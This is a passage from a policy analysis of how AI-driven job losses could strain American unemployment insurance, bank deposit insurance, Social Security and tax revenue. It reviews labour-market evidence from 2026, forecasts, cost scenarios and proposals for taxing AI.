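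The FDIC can also recover its losses from surviving banks without waiting for a new law. States raise employers' taxes after a recession too, but legislatures have often limited the increases. Charging survivors only works if they cannot leave the insurance system. After the largest insured bank in Kansas failed in 1923, others began to withdraw to avoid higher premiums. In 1926 the state supreme court ruled that banks could leave without further liability if they gave up the bonds or cash they had deposited as security. Many did, and 28.6 percent of insured deposits in failed Kansas banks were never recovered.

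The FDIC and state unemployment insurance programs can both borrow from the Treasury. Banks across the country would repay the FDIC's loans, but a state must tax employers in what may be a depressed local economy. The FDIC is also much faster. In 2023 officials extended coverage over a weekend, while unemployed people in 2020 needed an act of Congress to get extra help, and many then waited weeks for payment.

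These powers would be less useful after a lasting shock. Higher premiums work if the surviving banks return to profit, and supervisors can only act on risks they recognise.

### From lost jobs to failed banks

So far, the link between AI job losses and bank failures appears only in scenarios, which no actual wave of job losses has tested.

Banks consider well-paid office workers among their safest customers. Savings and severance pay may let these workers keep making loan payments for months after a layoff, but they also tend to have large mortgages. Lenders estimate the chance of default from past recessions, which mostly hit lower-paid workers harder, so those estimates could be too low if AI displaces office workers.

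A mortgage default costs the bank money only if selling the home does not cover the debt. Suppose a programmer owes $400,000 on a $500,000 house, and selling it would cost 10 percent of the price. If house prices fall by 10 percent, the sale raises $405,000 and the bank loses nothing. If prices fall by 25 percent, it raises $337,500 and the bank loses $62,500, or about 16 percent of the loan. In a city where AI displaced many office workers at once, more owners would have to sell and fewer people could afford to buy, so defaults would rise as prices fell. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that the government rescued in 2008, would bear part of this loss because they guarantee about half of American home loans.

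Credit cards and other unsecured loans have no collateral, so the bank loses most of what a defaulting customer owes. Banks would also lose money on business loans if customers used AI to do work they used to buy from software firms, translation agencies or call centres. Lower demand for office space would hurt landlords and the banks that lend to them. Other borrowers would gain from cheaper AI services, which would offset part of the losses for a bank that lends to many industries.

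A bank's capital absorbs these losses before the insurer pays anything. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital, $40 billion of mortgages, $10 billion of consumer loans and $20 billion of business loans. It loses 16 percent on a mortgage that defaults, 80 percent on a consumer loan and 40 percent on a business loan. If 5 percent of each kind default, the bank loses $1.12 billion, about a ninth of its capital. Almost 45 percent of each kind would have to default to use up the capital. A bank that lent mainly against office buildings, or in one city that depended on office work, could fail much sooner.

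The Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test gives a rough idea of how much banks could lose, although it modelled a severe recession and not displacement by AI. It assumed that unemployment would reach 10 percent and house prices would fall by a third. The 22 large banks in the test would have lost about $550 billion, including $158 billion on credit cards, but all would have stayed above the minimum capital requirement. The test did not cover small banks, many of which lend heavily against commercial property, and it assumed that unemployment would start to fall again in the second year. Lasting displacement would give banks less chance to rebuild their capital from profits.

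Central banks have begun to consider AI in their scenarios, but mostly for dangers other than job losses. The Bank of England will include AI in a 2027 test of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and disrupted services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank is considering turmoil caused by AI for its next exercise covering the whole financial system, but has not decided. Its current exercise, on private lending and investment, already assumes a deep recession in which AI companies lose value and AI development slows. This scenario is almost the opposite of mass displacement, which would happen because AI worked well.

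The European Central Bank study *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) also considers adoption in the wider economy. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that AI agents could speed up runs by moving deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). If AI also caused the loan losses that started a run, supervisors would have even less time to act than they had in 2023.

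## How correlated would job losses from AI be?

The strain that AI puts on these schemes will depend on how many people lose work together and how long they stay out of it. The argument that the strain would be severe has five premises:

1. Many workers would lose work at about the same time.
2. The losses would cross occupations and regions, so moving or retraining would help less than usual.
3. The losses would last.
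4. The losses would shrink the contribution base.
5. Total output would not fall along with wages.

The first four are about how badly the schemes would run short, and the last is about whether the country would still have the income to cover the shortfall.

### One release, thousands of employers

The release of a better language model changes what thousands of employers can automate in the same week, whereas a robot bought by a car maker does a few tasks in one plant. If the new model can reliably match invoices to orders and the old one could not, an insurer in Hartford, a hospital in Phoenix and a furniture wholesaler in Atlanta can all consider employing fewer clerks. The release is a common shock to these clerks, even though they work in different industries.

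However, a model's release does not lead directly to layoffs, because each employer still has to test the model, connect it to its own records, decide who answers for mistakes and reorganise the remaining work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor made this case at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, with electricity as one of their precedents. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until their owners redesigned the whole layout, which took decades.

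Employers may also keep people they could do without. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, cites the political writer Richard Hanania's reasons why a manager might do so, which include having someone to share the blame with and not wanting to feel like a bad person. Some jobs also turn out to be harder to automate than experts expect. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* gives the example of radiology, which is more popular than ever a decade after the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that nobody should train for it any more.

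These are good reasons to expect a lag between capability and layoffs, but they do not establish how long it will be. It could be shorter this time, since software rarely needs a new building. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46 percent of American adults were using language models at work by the middle of 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. AI agents might also do part of the reorganising, though Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they are ready for this. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and in their tests expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that agents produced.

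The length of the lag matters as much to an unemployment fund as the number of jobs. In October 2026 Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated that up to 9 percent of workers could be displaced during the transition to AI. That would be about 14 million American employees. At the pace of late 2026, Americans file about 10 million new unemployment claims a year. If every displaced worker filed one claim, the effect would be:

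| Period over which employers adopt AI | Extra claims a year | Increase over the pace of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 7 million | 70% |
| 5 years | 2.8 million | 28% |
| 10 years | 1.4 million | 14% |
| 20 years | 0.7 million | 7% |

The two-year case is comparable to the recession of 2007 to 2009, when the number of people starting benefits rose by 84 percent. Over 20 years, the same displacement would raise the fund's costs by a modest and fairly predictable amount.

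Uneven adoption protects a fund only if employers act at different times, and a recession could make many of them act at once. Briggs found that automation disrupts work little while the economy is healthy and much more when it slows. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. A firm might own the necessary software for years but use it to replace people only when falling sales force the firm to cut costs.

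### Few layoffs and little hiring

No wave of layoffs had arrived by December 2026. New unemployment claims fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the lowest since May 1969, according to *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (ABC News, 2026). Seasonal adjustment makes figures from around Thanksgiving unreliable, but the four-week average was also very low, at 194,000. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The rate also fell, from 2.9 to 2.4 percent, among people over 25 with at least a bachelor's degree, many of whom do the kind of office work that language models can do.

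Payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November, after growing by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, treats the November figure as ordinary noise and expects both slow job growth and falling unemployment to continue into at least early 2027. Some of the fall in unemployment could reflect people giving up looking for work, since the labour force was about a million smaller than a year earlier. But Berger doubts that the labour force is really shrinking, and the share of adults in it has barely changed since January.

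A firm can cut jobs without dismissing anyone. If 15 percent of its clerks leave each year and it replaces none of them, it will have half as many clerks after a little over four years. Clerks who retire or leave for other jobs file no claims. A graduate who would have taken one of those jobs cannot file one either, because she has no record of covered work. Displacement therefore produces a surge of claims mainly when employers cut jobs faster than people leave them.

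*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes how the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimated the number of white-collar jobs that never opened. They extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to 2026. Actual employment was about 31.9 million, 1.5 million below the trend. It had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to employers not hiring rather than to layoffs, but they caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

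Reduced hiring can still cost an unemployment fund money, because people already receiving benefits claim them for longer. In November, 1.9 million people, or 28 percent of the unemployed, had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, which is longer than regular benefits last in almost every state.

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. Three percent of employed Americans is about 5 million people. But at September 2026's rate of 1.6 million layoffs a month, there would have been nearly 70 million layoffs over the same period, so losses on that scale could easily go unnoticed in the total. Workers may also be wrong about why they lost a job, and the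 question doesn't count people whom employers decided not to hire because of AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If employers respond to AI by hiring less, people at the start of their careers should be affected first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this effect in monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far AI can do or already does their tasks, and tracked employment in each by age. By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to that of their peers in less exposed ones. The figure controls for shocks to individual firms, so it does not reflect companies cutting all their staff equally.

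In August 2026 the revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extended the records to June 2026. On a simpler measure without that control, employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. For example, if employment in the less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to about 89. 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作*, puts the gap at about 15 percent in July 2025 on the same measure, so it widened by about four percentage points in eleven months.

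Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring, not from people leaving or losing jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew about 6 percent, and employment in even the most exposed occupations grew about 4 percent, according to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*.

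Critics question whether AI caused the gap. The Argument points out that the decline began as soon as ChatGPT appeared, before most companies knew how to use it. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate unemployment risk by occupation and place. They found that the risk in occupations exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Rising interest rates are one possible explanation, since they hit technology companies hard.

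The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations or control for exposure to interest rates. It shrinks when they control for education, and is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the gap predates generative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI has caused.

Other studies have found less evidence that AI is reducing employment. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, writing in Liberty Street Economics (2026), tested whether online job postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations after late 2022 and found little sign of a separate AI effect. In the bank's district, many more firms reported retraining workers in exposed jobs than reducing hiring. An October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment,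 according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. Unemployment in this group is always highest in summer, so they compared June to August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. The group's unemployment rate did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the result. However, a brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that unemployment among new graduates rose 1.6 points in three years, to 5.6 percent in early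 2026. The brief measures that rise from an unusually strong job market and has no comparison group.

The payroll and household results can both be right. A graduate who hoped to write software but manages a shop instead widens the gap in exposed occupations without raising unemployment. The household survey also includes few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a modest effect. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people into some jobs, but most of these young people seem to be finding other work. For an insurance fund, that is a very different problem from mass layoffs.

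### Losses across occupations and regions

The coal bust hit mining counties, and industrial robots went mostly to car plants. Losses from language models could be harder for a national fund to spread, because people write reports, answer customers and check records in nearly every industry and city.

There are early signs that AI's effects on employment are spreading across industries. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs report from autumn 2026 that shows unemployment rising with AI exposure in finance, telecommunications, technical services and administration. But most job cuts that employers link to AI have been at technology companies, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). Wilkins also cites the *Financial Times*'s caution that the evidence comes only from the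 United States, where the aftermath of the pandemic could explain the rise.

Retraining helps as long as there are some kinds of work AI can't do. A paralegal who retrains as an insurance claims adjuster may be moving from one exposed job to another, but one who becomes a nurse is not. Health care added an average of 30,000 jobs a month over the year to October 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found flat or rising employment in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their work rather than replace it. So far, job losses seem to have spread across different kinds of office work but not beyond it. Better robots could spread them to other work, and a 50-year-old with a mortgage cannot always afford to spend years training as a nurse.

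Remote work could spread losses between regions. An employer can replace a remote worker in Ohio and another in Oregon with the same system, and neither state could predict the resulting claims on its fund from local conditions. The evidence is mixed. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment among recent graduates in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work, but the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found remains after they control for remote work.

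### How long the losses would last

A job can disappear for good without leaving anyone permanently unemployed. Routine jobs did not return after the recessions in which they disappeared, but total employment recovered each time. The Argument cites James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross's study of telephone operators, whose jobs were eliminated by automatic switching. Later generations of young women found other work, but the operators suffered. The Argument also cites Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's estimate that industrial robots lowered American employment between 1990 and 2007. There was no mass unemployment in that case either.

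These cases suggest that workers already in a job bear most of the lasting losses, while the labour market as a whole adapts. An insurance scheme would then face long claims from a limited group. With AI, the pattern has so far been the opposite, as experienced workers have kept their jobs and newcomers have missed out on jobs. Newcomers can move into other kinds of work more easily, so the damage should be less lasting, although those who don't get a first job also lose the experience that leads to a better one.

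AI might not follow either precedent, because it could also learn the new jobs. An automatic telephone switch could not do the typing that a former operator took up. A general AI system that improves every few months might take over a displaced bookkeeper's next occupation while she was still training for it. Job losses would then last if AI learned new work faster than the economy created work that people do better. The late-2026 employment figures cannot show which will be faster, because most people who lose jobs still find others.

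### Forecasts for the next decade

Forecasters disagree widely about both the size and the timing of job losses:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years |
| McKinsey Global Institute | Reported in October 2026 | 6 to 16 million American workers may need to change occupation by 2035 |
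| Joseph Briggs, Goldman Sachs | October 2026 | Up to 9 percent of workers displaced during the transition to AI |
| Goldman Sachs, outlook for 2027 | November 2026 | No recession in 2027; larger effects of AI on jobs in later years |

These forecasts give possibilities or ranges, not probabilities, and they measure different things. For its figure, about 7 percent of employees at the midpoint, McKinsey assumes that there will be other occupations to move to. If 7 percent of employees changed occupation evenly over nine years, most of them might never need a long spell of benefits.

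Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so it has not yet failed, but unemployment is lower now than in late 2025. Amodei has since suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do more of the remaining 10 percent. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now than it has.

AI researchers have given probabilities for what machines will be able to do, but not for how many people will lose work. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2037, and a 50 percent chance by 2116, that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every task instead of every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2047. The 69-year gap between the answers to such similar questions suggests that the researchers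 had no firm view. AI has advanced so much since 2023 that both 50 percent dates may well be too late.

### Wages and the contribution base

Schemes can lose income even if nobody makes a claim. Suppose a displaced analyst moves from a job paying $100,000 to one paying $50,000. Social Security loses $6,200 a year in contributions, but a state unemployment fund that taxes only the first $7,000 of pay loses nothing once she is back at work. The low cap on taxable wages that leaves many state funds short of money therefore protects their income when pay falls, though not when employment falls.

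The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs would also mainly affect Social Security. If each had paid $60,000 and the people who would have held them earned nothing, the programme would lose about $11 billion a year, or less than 1 percent of its income. Most of those people presumably have other jobs, so the true loss is smaller.

The contribution base is still growing. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.0 percent over the year to November 2026, and the number of jobs rose by about half a percent. If hours stayed the same, total wages grew by about 3.5 percent before inflation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employers were adjusting the number of young people they employed rather than base pay. The premise that AI will shrink the contribution base therefore depends on future displacement, or on wages growing more slowly than the benefits they fund.

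### Income lost and income moved

Unlike a pandemic, which destroys income, automation may only move it to other people. When a pandemic closes a restaurant, the cook loses her wages, the owner loses the profits and nobody gets the meals. But an insurer that replaces a claims handler with software still processes the claims, and her salary goes to the insurer's owners, to the software company or to customers through lower premiums.

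To see why this matters to a government, suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year, of which $600 billion goes to wages and $400 billion to profits. The government taxes wages at 20 percent and profits at 10 percent, and spends all the revenue. Then a tenth of workers, who earned the average wage, lose their jobs and receive half their old pay in benefits. In the pandemic case, output falls by a tenth, while in the automation case it rises by 2 percent and the whole gain goes to profits.

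| $ billion a year | Before | Pandemic | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 900 | 1,020 |
| Wages | 600 | 540 | 540 |
| Profits | 400 | 360 | 480 |
| Tax at the old rates | 160 | 144 | 156 |
| Other government spending | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Unemployment benefits | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 46 | 34 |
| Profits after tax, if a tax on profits fills the shortfall | 360 | 278 | 398 |

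Job losses are equal in the two cases, and the government runs short of money in both. Output rises under automation, but tax revenue falls because income has moved from wages to profits, which this government taxes at half the rate.

In the pandemic, any tax to cover the shortfall takes money from a country that is already poorer, so it makes sense for the government to borrow and repay after the recovery. With automation, the government can raise the tax on profits from 10 to about 17 percent, pay all the benefits and still leave owners with more than they had before. It can do this every year, which matters if the jobs never return.

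The advantage is smaller if the profits go to foreign owners, or if competition forces firms to pass the savings on to customers. In the second case, a tax on consumption would capture more of the gain. Output could fall if displaced workers cut their spending by more than owners increased theirs, although unemployment benefits would reduce that risk.

Some evidence suggests that output is holding up. Wilkins reports financial researcher Eric Basmajian's analysis of information, professional services and finance, the three American sectors that use AI most. Their productivity growth has risen from 2.2 percent a year before 2022 to a trend of 5.0 percent since. Productivity is output per hour of work, so it can rise because firms produce more or because they employ fewer people, and the *Financial Times* cautions that lower headcount may explain much of the increase. Even so, firms that maintained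 their output with fewer workers would fit the case of income moving from wages to profits. However, these sectors account for only about 15 percent of jobs, and Goldman forecasts growth of only 2.4 percent for the whole economy in 2027.

Goldman's view of recessions complicates the comparison. If employers wait for a slump before they replace people, the largest wave of claims will come when output and profits are falling, and the government will at first face something close to the pandemic case. The extra profits will be available to tax only in the recovery, when output returns but the jobs do not. The government would then need to borrow during the slump and repay the debt by taxing profits afterwards, because payroll contributions might not recover enough to cover it.

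### Telling a common shock from ordinary turnover

At the end of 2026, the evidence supports the premises unequally:

| Premise | Evidence so far | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Losses come at the same time | Mostly a forecast; layoffs are very low | Claims from exposed occupations rise together in many states |
| Losses cross occupations and regions | Some support within office work, mainly in hiring | Displaced office workers also struggle to find other kinds of work |
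| Losses last | A forecast; past technologies eliminated jobs without mass unemployment | More claimants use up their benefits while output grows |
| The contribution base shrinks | Not yet; total wages are growing | Taxable wages fall, or keep falling behind output |
| Output does not fall with wages | Consistent with the data so far, but untested by mass displacement | Output and profits grow while total wages fall |

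A sudden wave of job losses would be obvious in total unemployment claims, but a slow one might not be. Weekly claims ranged from 181,000 to just under 230,000 during 2026. If employers displaced 14 million people evenly over two years, weekly claims would rise by about 135,000, far more than the normal variation. If they did so over 20 years, weekly claims would rise by about 13,000, well within that variation.

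Claims by occupation would be more sensitive. If exposed occupations normally produced a fifth of all claims, an extra 13,000 a week from those occupations would raise their claims by about a third. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) begins this work by linking new claims to AI exposure scores. Such a comparison needs several years of earlier data, because Frank and colleagues found that risk had risen before ChatGPT. It also needs data on hiring by age and occupation, because claims may stay low for years while employers shrink their staff by not replacing people who leave.

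## The size of the bill and who could pay it

The cost of a wave of AI job losses to the American unemployment funds depends on how many people claim, how much they draw each week and for how long. The U.S. Department of Labor expects the system to cover 155.5 million workers in fiscal 2026 and to pay an average of $469 a week, so 26 weeks of benefit cost about $12,200 a person. If every displaced worker drew all 26 weeks, on top of ordinary claims, the bill would be:

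| Share of workers displaced | People | Cost | Compared with state reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 million | $19 billion | One quarter |
| 5 percent | 7.8 million | $95 billion | 1.3 times |
| 10 percent | 15.6 million | $190 billion | 2.5 times |

The states held $75.3 billion at the end of 2025, so displacing about 4 percent of workers would use up the total. The department expects state taxes to raise $44.6 billion in fiscal 2026 and regular benefits to cost $40.9 billion. As long as taxes still covered those benefits, ordinary claims would not draw on the $75.3 billion.

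Even the largest of these bills is less than a quarter of the roughly $850 billion that governments paid to unemployed people during the pandemic. It is fairly small because benefits stop after 26 weeks, even if the claimant hasn't found work. Paying the same 15.6 million people $469 a week for as long as they were out of work would cost $379 billion a year.

### Changing the assumptions

| Change to the calculation | Cost of displacing 5 percent of workers |
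|---|---|
| None | $95 billion |
| Only half of displaced workers claim | $47 billion |
| Claims last 15.2 weeks, the average expected for fiscal 2026 | $55 billion |
| The average benefit is $600 a week | $121 billion |
| Benefits last 52 weeks | $190 billion |
| Benefits replace 75 percent of the average wage for 26 weeks | $227 billion |

Only about a third of claimants use up their benefits in an ordinary year, so an assumed average of 26 weeks is pessimistic for a healthy job market. The assumption is less pessimistic if many people with similar skills are looking for work at once. Displaced office workers would also draw more than $469 in states with a high maximum benefit.

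The 52-week case could arise under a bill from Senator Ron Wyden, which Blake reports would let benefits last that long once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. Displacing 5 percent of covered workers would pass that threshold if none of them found other jobs, raising unemployment from 4.0 to about 8.6 percent.

With 5 percent fewer workers, the state funds would collect about $2 billion a year less in contributions, which would hardly affect them. But Social Security's retirement fund would lose about $57 billion a year. Within two years its combined losses would exceed the $95 billion benefit bill, and they would continue after the benefits had stopped.

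The comparison with $75.3 billion also treats the states' separate reserves as one fund. California's $20 million would support about 1,700 people for 26 weeks at the national average benefit, so the state would have to borrow to pay almost all claimants. Alaska has about a fiftieth of California's population but held $820 million, according to the U.S. Department of Labor, which could support 67,000 people on the same terms.

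Almost any tax or fund can pay for a slump in one region or industry, but far fewer would still bring in money if wages fell everywhere.

### Larger reserves and a higher taxable wage

Money already in a reserve is available whatever happens to wages later. Another $115 billion would let the states cover the 10 percent case once, if they pooled the money. Raising it over ten years would take about 0.12 percent of wages at employers who pay into the funds, or $1.80 a week for a worker earning the average weekly wage of about $1,500. The funds are already growing, and the department projects that they will hold $142 billion by the end of fiscal 2031 if there is no recession. At the benefit levels it expects by then, that would be enough to cover about 6 percent of workers being displaced.

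Many states tax too little of each worker's pay to save at that rate. In 22 states, the taxable wage rises automatically with average pay. *Back to the base-ics* (Raderman 2026), a study for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, finds that these states tax about half of all wages. The other states tax only around 20 percent, down from 30 percent in 2000, and raise less revenue relative to the size of their economies despite higher tax rates. California still uses the $7,000 federal minimum, unchanged since 1983, so it taxes about 7 percent of the pay of a worker earning the state's average wage. It has charged employers its highest set of rates for two decades and still ran out of money in both recessions.

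Eight states raise the taxable wage only when their fund runs low. Raderman finds that this worked fairly well in the 2000s, but by the mid-2010s these states were collecting no more than those that leave the decision to their legislatures, because the share of wages they taxed had shrunk so much.

A state that raises the taxable wage can lower the tax rate to offset the added cost of employing workers. Employers may otherwise object that workers are becoming more expensive just as software is becoming a cheaper alternative. Suppose an employer has a cook earning $20,000 and an engineer earning $80,000. A 4 percent tax on the first $7,000 costs $280 for each of them. A 0.8 percent tax on the first $50,000 raises the same $560 in total, but costs $160 for the cook and $400 for the engineer. This makes low-paid workers cheaper to employ, though it slightly increases the incentive to automate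 the engineer's job.

A higher limit on taxable wages would also make the fund's revenue more sensitive to falling pay, which barely affects it under a $7,000 limit. If the same event emptied the reserve and lowered wages across the country, a tax on wages could not quickly refill it. States therefore have to save before the job losses begin, while unemployment is low and the need is hard to see.

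### Sharing the risk between states

A national pool would let idle savings in one state pay for claims in another. Reinsurance, or insurance for insurers, would cover only unusually large losses. Each state would pay a premium to a federal fund and receive help when its benefit costs rose well above normal.

States with large reserves could reasonably complain that they would be paying for other states' failure to save. Alaska has saved 4.56 percent of its covered wages, while California has saved almost nothing. A reinsurance fund can reduce this moral hazard by charging risky states more and making each state pay the first part of any loss.

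European governments have debated a shared unemployment fund since at least 1975, when a report for the European Commission proposed one. Opponents, especially in northern Europe, feared permanent payments to countries where unemployment is always high. A common solution is to compare each country's unemployment rate only with its own past rate, so a country with a high but steady rate receives nothing.

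That rule also makes the insurance payments shrink during a lasting shock. Suppose a country normally spends 0.4 percent of wages on benefits, and the pool pays half of any spending above the country's average over the previous ten years. If spending jumps to 1.4 percent, the pool pays 0.5 percent of wages in the first year. If spending stays there, the ten-year average rises and the payment falls each year until it reaches zero after ten years. The US Extended Benefits program has a similar flaw.

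In 2020 the European Union created a temporary loan scheme called SURE instead of a permanent pool. The European Commission borrowed on financial markets, with €25 billion in guarantees from member states, and lent the money to governments that were paying firms to keep workers on shorter hours. By the time the scheme closed at the end of 2022, the Commission had lent €98.4 billion to 19 countries, with the largest loans going to Italy and Spain. It estimated that borrowers saved about €9 billion in interest compared with borrowing on their own.

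SURE could help many countries at once because the EU borrowed the money from investors instead of relying on current contributions. But each government has to repay its own loan, so the scheme shared the cost of borrowing but not the losses. It also supported short-time work in jobs that firms expected to need again after the pandemic. Shorter hours would only postpone the layoff of a translator whose employer had switched permanently to software.

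If workers lost their jobs across the country at once, an American pool could draw on the savings of states like Alaska, but it would need another source of money once those ran out.

### Federal borrowing

The Treasury can raise that money quickly. At the end of fiscal 2025, the federal account that lends to state unemployment funds owed the Treasury's general fund $15 billion, and the account that pays for extended benefits owed it another $6 billion. The extended-benefits account also owed the lending account about $2.5 billion from the recession that began in 2007, which the department expects to clear in fiscal 2028.

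Borrowing is affordable if the bill comes only once. A debt of $190 billion would cost about $6 billion a year at 3.1 percent, the interest rate the department assumes for state loans in 2026. But borrowing $379 billion every year for permanent support would make the interest grow without limit unless some tax eventually paid for it.

If wages had fallen everywhere, the government would have to levy that tax mainly on profits or spending. About three-quarters of federal revenue now comes from taxes on work, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a list of options from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator.

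### Finding the money that used to be wages

Taxing AI companies' profits would raise little now. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Microsoft paid an effective rate of 2.4 percent instead of the standard 21 percent. One large break lets companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately instead of over several years. This mostly postpones the tax, so some of the revenue should arrive when companies build data centres more slowly.

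Much of the gain from automation may go to companies that use AI, not to those that sell it. Suppose AI displaces 5 percent of covered workers, who earned the average wage of about $78,000. Their employers save about $600 billion a year in pay. If the AI systems cost a fifth as much as the workers, AI companies receive $120 billion in sales, and the remaining $480 billion becomes higher profits or lower prices. The rate needed to raise $95 billion in one year then depends greatly on what the government taxes:

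| What the government taxes | Amount available to tax | Rate needed to raise $95 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI sales that replace these workers | $120 billion | 79 percent |
| Their employers' savings, if kept as profit | $480 billion | 20 percent |
| Wages at employers who pay into the state funds | About $9.7 trillion | 1 percent |
| Electricity used by data centres | 176 billion kilowatt-hours | 54 cents a kilowatt-hour |

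The electricity figure comes from a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas, which Leddy describes in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The bill would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour, which Salinas expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. A year's revenue would pay for 26 weeks of benefits for about 144,000 people.

An AI sales tax would also apply to AI that replaces no workers, so the necessary rate could be much lower than 79 percent. But a 3 percent tax would raise $95 billion a year only if yearly AI sales reached about $3.2 trillion.

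ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* questions whether a new tax is necessary. It argues that labour's share of income would have to fall dramatically for many years to erode the tax base, because economic growth enlarges that base. The arithmetic supports this if the change is gradual. If the economy grows by 2.4 percent a year and pay starts at 58 percent of GDP, its share would have to fall by about 1.4 percentage points a year just to stop total pay from growing. But benefits and other public spending grow too, and a sudden loss of jobs could leave a budget gap even if total pay recovered later.

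### Would a tax slow useful adoption?

A tax on computing power raises the cost of AI at every stage of production. A hospital would pay it when using AI to read a scan, and an insurer would pay it again when using AI to process the bill. Patients would eventually bear both charges, even when the AI helped doctors without replacing anyone. The economist Brian Albrecht, quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), calls such a tax "about as bad as a tax can be".

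A government can avoid taxing the same product repeatedly by taxing only what consumers buy. *Future tax policy*, by Korinek and Lee Lockwood, distinguishes final AI services, such as a household's chatbot subscription, from AI that businesses use as productive capital, and proposes taxing only the first for now. This protects productivity, but it exempts AI that might replace workers, such as an insurer's claims software. A government that took this advice would have to tax the insurer's profits or its customers' spending to collect revenue from the insurer's savings from the software.

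Some slowing of AI adoption might be worthwhile. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) cites research by Falk and Tsoukalas arguing that a firm laying off workers ignores the sales other firms lose when those workers buy less. A tax could make the firm take that cost into account. Slower adoption would also spread the claims over more years. But a tax that prevents displacement raises less money, so a government cannot maximise both revenue and prevention. It also cannot easily tell an AI system that replaces a paralegal from one that helps her take on more clients.

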